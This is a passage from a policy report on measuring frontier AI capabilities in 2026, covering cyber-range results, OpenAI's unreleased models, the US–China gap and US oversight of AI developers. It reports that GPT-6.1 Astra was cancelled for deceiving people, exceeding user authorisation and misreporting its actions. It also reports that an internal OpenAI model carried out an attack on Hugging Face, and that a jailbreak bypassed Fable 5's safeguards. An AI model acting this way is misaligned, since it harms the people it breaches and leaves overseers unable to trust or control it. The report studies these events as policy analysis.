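| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95 to 98 per cent takes the model from completing the whole task one time in five to completing it about half the time, though the same gain would look minor on most benchmarks.

AISI's averages suggest that something like this happened. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, which corresponds to a 95.3 per cent chance of success at each step. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to 97.6 per cent. Halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent, would therefore be enough to explain the difference between the two models.

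The formula overestimates how often models complete the whole attack, though. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish 22 per cent of its attempts, but it finished none, and that Mythos Preview would finish 46 per cent, but it finished 30 per cent. Chance could explain either shortfall on its own, but Kimi K3 also fell short, finishing 10 per cent against a predicted 25. The most likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others and models get stuck on them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI describes GLM-5.2 keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. If one hard step holds a model back, learning to get past it can open up much of the remaining route at once, which would be a real jump in capability under any scoring rule.

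Even where the jump comes from the all-or-nothing measure, a government has reason to care about it. An attacker who wants control of a whole network must complete all 32 steps, and the average number completed matters only as a sign of how close he is. A defence ministry that tracked only complete attacks would have seen no successes before April 2026 and then three in ten attempts. Tracking average steps as well would have shown it that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

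The number of attempts also affects when a model becomes dangerous. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one complete attack. At 30 per cent per attempt, that chance rises to 97 per cent. By AISI's figures, a full-length run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so ten would have cost less than $1,000. An attacker who can retry cheaply, against a target that doesn't notice the failures, will become dangerous before the success rate for a single attempt changes much.

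### Epoch's check on the jump

Some sceptics said that Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber-only version of Epoch's capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

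All-or-nothing scoring cannot account for all of Mythos Preview's jump. The model also made big jumps where partial credit was given, on ExploitBench and on AISI's ranges, which Epoch scored by average steps. Two other benchmarks that contributed to the overall jump score each task as a success or a failure, so their scoring may have exaggerated it.

Epoch attributes part of the disagreement with the sceptics to saturated benchmarks. The rest came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests used an early version, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, while others used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners.

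"Cyber skill" also covers at least two abilities, and the evidence for a jump is much stronger for one of them. Epoch is confident that Mythos Preview was far ahead at exploiting known weaknesses, but less sure that it was far ahead at finding new ones. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the rise may have come from people looking harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software whose maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools.

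A general index is a poor way to detect a sudden jump in cyber skill. Epoch AI's main index rose in small steps through 2025, from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The largest step was 3.7 points, or about three months of progress at the usual rate. Over roughly the same period, models went from solving no expert-level cyber challenges to solving some. Epoch's series ends in December 2025, so it does not show whether general ability also jumped in April. If only cyber skill jumped, an average would hide most of the change. In an index with five equally weighted subjects, like CAISI's, a seven-month jump in one subject adds only about six weeks to the total.

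### How long an assessment lasts

When AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, no model had finished Cooling Tower. In May it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, had done so. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April, so AISI's first report understated the capability of a model already in use when the report came out.

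The estimate of an eight-month doubling time lasted about eight months. Ministers cited it in December, and AISI had replaced it internally by February, but the public did not learn of the change until May. If the 4.7-month doubling time is right, the horizon of the best model grows 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year. Defenders who rely on a year-old test would then be preparing for attacks about a sixth as long as those the newest models can carry out.

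AISI responded to Mythos Preview by building harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest of them, Zero Energy, as a network with no planted route to its target. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it every time, which AISI had not expected. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on all 11 attempts it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer, never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI: "It was solved the first time we used it".

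Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The network had automatic defences but no security staff, it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. AISI plans to fix this, which may make the range harder. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the mistake probably doesn't explain why the newer models did better.

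OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published these results on 1 December. Customers had therefore had access to the model, with safeguards on, for almost three months before the public learned what it could do without them. According to the Romanian site cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI said that progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept raising them through the year. The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

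Moonshot's Kimi K3 repeated the April result, completing "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Moonshot released it on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, UK AISI and CAISI noted, four publicly released closed models had also finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. A first completion is a poor way to date a lag because it depends so much on luck. By that measure China was a little over three months behind, but Kimi K3 could easily have failed all ten times, and it would then have looked no better than Opus 4.6. Its average of 17 steps was only one more than that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before Kimi K3.

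AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. While only a few companies have models with a given skill, they can restrict who uses it, and defenders with access can find and fix weaknesses first. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or ensure that the safeguards stay in place. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI measured for cyber skills in the summer, one of them would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects this some time in 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI's measured lag is an unreliable basis for predicting the date, because it comes from open models that had caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and February 2026 but had not yet matched the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

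## OpenAI's unreleased models, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can test a model only if its developer sells it, publishes it or lends it to them, and companies often do none of these with their best model. OpenAI's unreleased models are the easiest to study, because the company has repeatedly announced what an internal model had achieved, mostly in mathematics, before any customer could use it. These announcements show roughly how far a company's internal models can be ahead of its products.

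### From the olympiad to Astra

On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher, Alexander Wei, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that fewer than 9 per cent of contestants reach that level each year. The model sometimes took hours over a problem. The blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* notes that the model was not GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to launch.

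OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, when the olympiad model was still months from release. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney use the two models to argue that companies increasingly have systems well ahead of anything the public can use. When the public got the olympiad model is hard to say, because a developer can train an experimental model further, make it cheaper to run and sell it under another name. The model that reached gold-medal level may therefore never have had its own release date.

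In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, as it reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten problems where the main question had gone at least a decade without progress. The company credited an internal version of Astra, "our next major model", and said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers 33 days later.

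### The model behind 722 manuscripts

By then OpenAI already had a model that was better at mathematics. On 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI says these rumours and a "step change in performance of our internal model" led it to try the model on all the unsolved ones. About 88 hours after starting, the model's agents had a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

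On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, produced by an internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, presumes this is the model that tackled Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had expanded these trials because the model had saturated the company's existing mathematics benchmarks.

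Unsolved problems are useful replacements for a saturated benchmark because no model can have seen the answers in training, but this also means there is no answer key for marking the results. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof for about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean can confirm that an argument is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

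Human readers have to check the other results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, and also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some manuscripts are also barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, at a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

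Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he is more sceptical about how OpenAI got them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he would treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. OpenAI has not published its prompts. Sutherland also wants it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

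An evaluator would most want to see those failures, because item response theory, the method behind CAISI's scores, needs a record of failures as well as successes. Neither 9 per cent (372 families divided by 4,000 problems) nor 18 per cent (722 manuscripts divided by 4,000) is a success rate. One problem can lead to several manuscripts, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

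The manuscripts give a lower bound on the model's mathematical ability. If each family has one main result, more than 150 of those results come with a Lean proof. Even if only these hold up, they far outnumber the ten problems OpenAI announced for Astra in August. But the manuscripts contain almost no evidence about whether the model can break into a network or do a week of office work.

OpenAI handled its next results differently. In late October it asked outside experts to explain its computer-science results and left publication of its physics results to another group of experts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. That should make the claims easier to trust, but a result can then exist for some time before anyone outside a small group sees it.

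On 29 November, Infobae still described the model behind the 722 manuscripts as not public. OpenAI had said it was working on a responsible release but had not given a date or the model's name. If the company sells it under a product name, outsiders may not be able to tell it is the same model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less inclined than before to avoid tasks. It fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported it also deceived people more than its predecessor did.

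Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after confirming the cancellation. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and that, by the company's own figures, it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a corrected version of GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate development.

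For the 50 days in between, OpenAI's best product was weaker, at least in some respects, than a model it had already built. It is debatable whether a model that its developer considers unfit for sale should count toward a country's capability. The weights still exist after a release is cancelled, so a government or a thief who obtained them would have the capability too. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a risk to whoever uses it, so judging it by its test scores alone would overstate its value.

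### An attack its own developer did not recognise

Even the developer may not know what its internal models are doing. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* (2026) that an internal research model OpenAI never meant to release had played the main part. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July what its internal models had been doing, OpenAI would probably have left out the attack even if it had answered honestly.

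### Why companies hold models back

Often a model is unreleased because it is not finished. OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. After training ends, the company still has to test the model and build safeguards, and it may find a reason not to release the model during testing.

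Safety concerns can also slow training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. Pausing training reduces a company's internal lead, whereas delaying the release of a finished model increases it.

Cost is another reason not to release a model. One that needs hours for a single problem, as the olympiad model did, would be expensive to offer to millions of people. But cost is a weaker explanation for holding back the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because an average result took about as much computing as three hours of a service OpenAI already sells.

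A company may also keep a model internal to protect its work from competitors, who can train their own models on a released model's answers, a method called distillation. Some people claim that DeepSeek did this with ChatGPT. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from distilling it, but not hackers who get into the company's systems. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warns that Chinese developers could distill a stolen internal model.

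Finally, a developer can gain more from using a model for research than from selling it. Acharya and Delaney say that internal models are increasingly able to do the research and engineering needed to build their successors. Chips that are serving customers cannot run research experiments at the same time. A company that expects a new model to speed up its own work therefore has a reason to keep the model internal for a while, particularly if its existing products still sell well.

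Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so that defenders could look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. AISI, METR and Epoch AI published measurements of it, so an analyst comparing countries could include it. By contrast, outsiders know OpenAI's mathematics model only through results that OpenAI selected.

In early December, OpenAI similarly offered GPT-6.2 Cyber to eligible customers only, according to Yicai's *OpenAI正式推出新模型GPT-6.2 Cyber* (2026). Restricted releases make it harder to decide which models count as released. If Mythos Preview counts, the estimated American frontier advanced in April; otherwise, it won't advance until the next model that anyone can buy.

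### Dating the delays

The table shows how long OpenAI's internal models are known to have existed before their general release.

| OpenAI model | First known internal use or test | General release | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | no clear date | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | from 3 September 2026 | at least 33 days |
| Model behind the 722 manuscripts | 1 September 2026 | none by 29 November 2026 | at least 89 days |
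| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | cancelled | none to measure |

The delays are minimums, because most are counted from the date on which OpenAI or the press first mentioned the model. Astra, for example, probably existed before 1 August, because the training that OpenAI paused after the July incident seems to have begun before the ten results appeared. The end dates are also debatable. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations on 3 September and to paying subscribers over the following days. It dates its launch of "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" to 7 October, which would make the delay 67 days if free users received the same model.

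The table is also not a representative sample. It includes only models that did something OpenAI wanted to announce or reporters found out about. OpenAI would not announce an ordinary internal model, or a remarkable one it wanted to keep secret. The table omits the models behind the First Proof attempts and the Erdős result because OpenAI did not name them, which makes them hard to match with products. The delay in days also does not measure the difference in ability, since a model can go unreleased for three months and be only slightly better than the one on sale.

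### Adjusting the gap between countries

To turn a published estimate of the American lead over China, which compares released models, into one of the lag between the best models the two countries actually have, an analyst would add the time by which the leader's internal models are ahead of its releases and subtract the same quantity for the follower:

true lag = public lag + leader's internal lead − follower's internal lead

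Suppose the public lag is 7 months, the leader's internal lead is 4 months and the follower's is 1 month. The true lag is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months. If the two internal leads are swapped, the true lag is 7 + 1 − 4 = 4 months. If the internal leads are equal, the public lag matches the true lag, even though it was measured without either country's best model. The formula assumes that both countries are improving at the same pace, since otherwise a month of Chinese progress and a month of American progress would represent different gains in capability.

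If the public lag is 7 months and Chinese labs have no internal lead, Astra's delay of about one month would raise the true lag to about 8 months. The three months for the mathematics model would raise it to 10, but only if that model is as far ahead in everything else as it is in mathematics. ChinaTalk's guess of two months would raise it to 9.

An error of three months matters less when measuring a leading model's capability than when measuring the lag between countries. Epoch's capabilities index rises by about 15 points a year, so three months correspond to a little under 4 points, which is less than the 7-point range of uncertainty around a leading model's score. But on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, the public lag was only a month and a half by the Artificial Analysis index. If American companies then had an internal lead of three months and Moonshot had none, the true lag was four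 and a half months, three times as long.

Holding models back can also make the public gap appear to close and then reopen. When China Daily reported Bloomberg's 3 per cent estimate in October, OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra and its mathematics model but had released neither. By late November, after further American releases, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was wide again. Some of the apparent widening probably came from models that American companies already had in October.

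### Chinese internal models

There is much less evidence about the follower's internal lead. Chinese companies seem to release their models quickly, usually with open weights, and they have good reasons to. For instance, Z.ai's benchmark scores directly affect its share price, so a strong model that nobody can test does little for the company. These habits suggest a small internal lead, perhaps a month or less.

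But they are evidence only about what companies do with the models they talk about. If a Chinese company kept a strong model to itself and said nothing, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had no such model. Beijing might also want a model with advanced cyber skills to stay unpublished. An estimate of China's hidden models based on how Chinese companies usually behave has the same weakness as the American missile estimate of 1960, which relied on assumed Soviet intentions.

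China may find it easier to learn about American internal models, because OpenAI announces some of its results and its staff and rivals talk about its work. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers who target these models could learn more about them than American national-security officials know, and it calls for the government to work more closely with developers to prevent this.

### Does competition keep the margin small?

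Arguably, no AI company can keep its unreleased models far ahead of its products for long, because it needs revenue and a rival may release something as good at any time. Between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A company that replaces its products this often has little time to develop unreleased models that are much more capable.

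It is also unclear whether internal models are far ahead in mathematics. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the size of Astra's jump over Fable and Sol in mathematics was unknown. Meta says its Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Before OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to make a breakthrough on related problems. They allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

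That last case also shows how large the margin might be. Buckmaster and Alpöge, both experts, had worked for almost a year, while OpenAI's agents produced a proof in less than four days. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he may have had better versions of Claude than the public. If OpenAI's agents benefited from the two men's ideas, the agents' speed is weaker evidence of the model's capability.

Competitive pressure to release a model applies only if the company can sell it. Competition did not lead OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra or, by late November, the mathematics model that OpenAI was known to be using almost three months earlier. Rivals may also have unreleased models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports mathematical advances by Anthropic and Google, at least one of them from an unreleased research version. If every leading company holds something back, competition can keep them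 close to one another in capability while the public, and any government that relies on public tests, stays some months behind.

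## Washington's access to its own companies' models

Companies often keep their best models internal for months, so a government that relies on public releases may learn what its own country has months late. Since 2023 the United States has tried compulsory reporting, testing by agreement with companies, and voluntary review before release. The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months. The table also includes a June 2026 national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI.

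| Arrangement | Who discloses | What and when | Does it reach internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Developers of the largest models, by obligation | Training plans, protection of the weights and safety-test results, from training onwards | Yes |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Five companies, voluntarily | Access to models before and after release | Only if the company offers them |
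| Order of 2 June 2026 | Any developer that volunteers | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Only if a release is planned or the developer asks for a ruling |
| Memorandum of 5 June 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| Framework of August 2026, as reported | Developers of closed models that volunteer | Nearly finished models, for up to 30 days before release | Hardly |

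### The reporting duty of 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the threshold corresponded roughly to a model with a trillion weights. A model of that size would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

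The reporting duty began with training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. But the government received reports about models rather than access to them, and the safety results came from the companies' own tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and did not replace the reporting duty.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, which judged DeepSeek V4 to be eight months behind the American frontier, also tests American models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026.

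According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators need this access to find out what a model can do. A group from several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the energy department, runs the tests, which focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

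This voluntary arrangement can work well when a company wants the government to know about a model. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, reports that Anthropic said it worked with federal officials on Claude Mythos Preview while only selected organisations had access, because attackers might have turned the model against American infrastructure. But a company that doesn't want to discuss an internal model can choose not to offer it to the government.

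CAISI also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If CAISI spent all of it on testing, it could pay for 200 to 600 runs like those ARC Prize made of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since.

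In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out that month's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected within weeks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI could not publish its assessments and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

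Despite the pause, CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but both are Chinese models. Officials with the right clearance may know much more about American models, but Congress, the states and allied governments cannot get that information from CAISI's publications.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days.

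The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or approval for new models.

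Thirty days is enough for a basic evaluation but leaves little time to spare. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and Britain's AISI spent two weeks just improving one model's setup for cyber tasks.

A bigger limitation is that the 30-day review period counts back from a planned release. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If no trusted partner had access earlier, the review period would have opened on 4 August, three days after OpenAI announced the internal version's ten mathematical results. The model behind the 722 manuscripts had no release date in late November, so its review period had not begun. The research model that played the main role in the Hugging Face attack would never have had a review period, since OpenAI did not intend to release it.

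A developer could still volunteer such a model for a ruling, but the benchmark measures only cyber skills. A model far ahead in biology or AI research would fall outside the order unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy from several suppliers. It does not require companies to disclose anything.

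Some of its provisions could improve the government's knowledge indirectly. It calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, a test range, and a reserve of outside experts available to agencies. It also directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology, including from distillation. Agency staff who help guard a model may learn something about it.

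The memorandum orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. It contains no matching instruction for American models. Spying on domestic companies would raise legal objections, but the omission means that Washington has an organised effort to find out what Chinese laboratories have, while relying mostly on voluntary disclosure from American ones.

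### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August, and an official said on 3 August that the review framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The following day, the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

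Outsiders know about the framework from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews. They reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints (copies saved during training).

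That request makes the test results more accurate, because a checkpoint may improve a lot before release. But it also means the government learns about a new capability only just before release, when the company's staff may have been using it for months.

While a model is under review, it reportedly has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a limit on the company's own staff. If she is right, a developer would have to restrict its own use of the model for up to 30 days, which would give it a strong reason not to volunteer early.

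The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones, although CAISI can download and test those anyway. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

Groups with opposing views on regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook that only companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

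### Changes since September

According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with him the same day. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

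In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference in the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 16 October. They address incidents during training and evaluation, when nearly all models are still internal. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and breaks through its operator's limits. It also defines near misses, which aviation regulators have long found useful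 to collect, and its practices include reporting.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order and almost two months before the review framework was ready. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected organisations. General customers got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that passed certain requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

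On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

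The legal basis was export control. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, which helps explain how such an order could affect users in America. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this use of the powers the first known of its kind. The government had a way to stop a model within three days of its release, even though the order of 2 June had ruled out licensing.

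Washington's information came from Amazon, which reported a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards and gave users Mythos-level capabilities, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon's interests were mixed because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models. Its contact in the government was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

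Anthropic said the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Officials seem to have been judging what an attacker could do with Fable 5 once its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was comparing those safeguards with the ones on other companies' models. AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, so the existence of a jailbreak shows little about how dangerous a model is. A useful assessment would also measure how long the jailbreak takes to find and what the jailbroken model can do that other models cannot.

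Washington had no agreed way to make that assessment, and the classified benchmark was not due until August. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described infighting in the capital and "industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk". *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) noted an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. The reported quarrel within the government was mainly about who should review models. The dispute over the size of the risk was mostly between the government and Anthropic.

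In late June the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to the Financial Times, he told Anthropic that it had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. An outsider cannot tell from any of this how large the risk had been or how much it fell.

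The government had a reasonable case for the suspension. If Amazon was right, attackers could have used the model while the government waited for a good measurement, and a mistaken suspension could be reversed within weeks. The same order would be much less effective against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. But the suspension stopped outside researchers from studying the models. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to follow how skills such as finding software flaws are developing, and that he worried restrictions would leave defenders less prepared.

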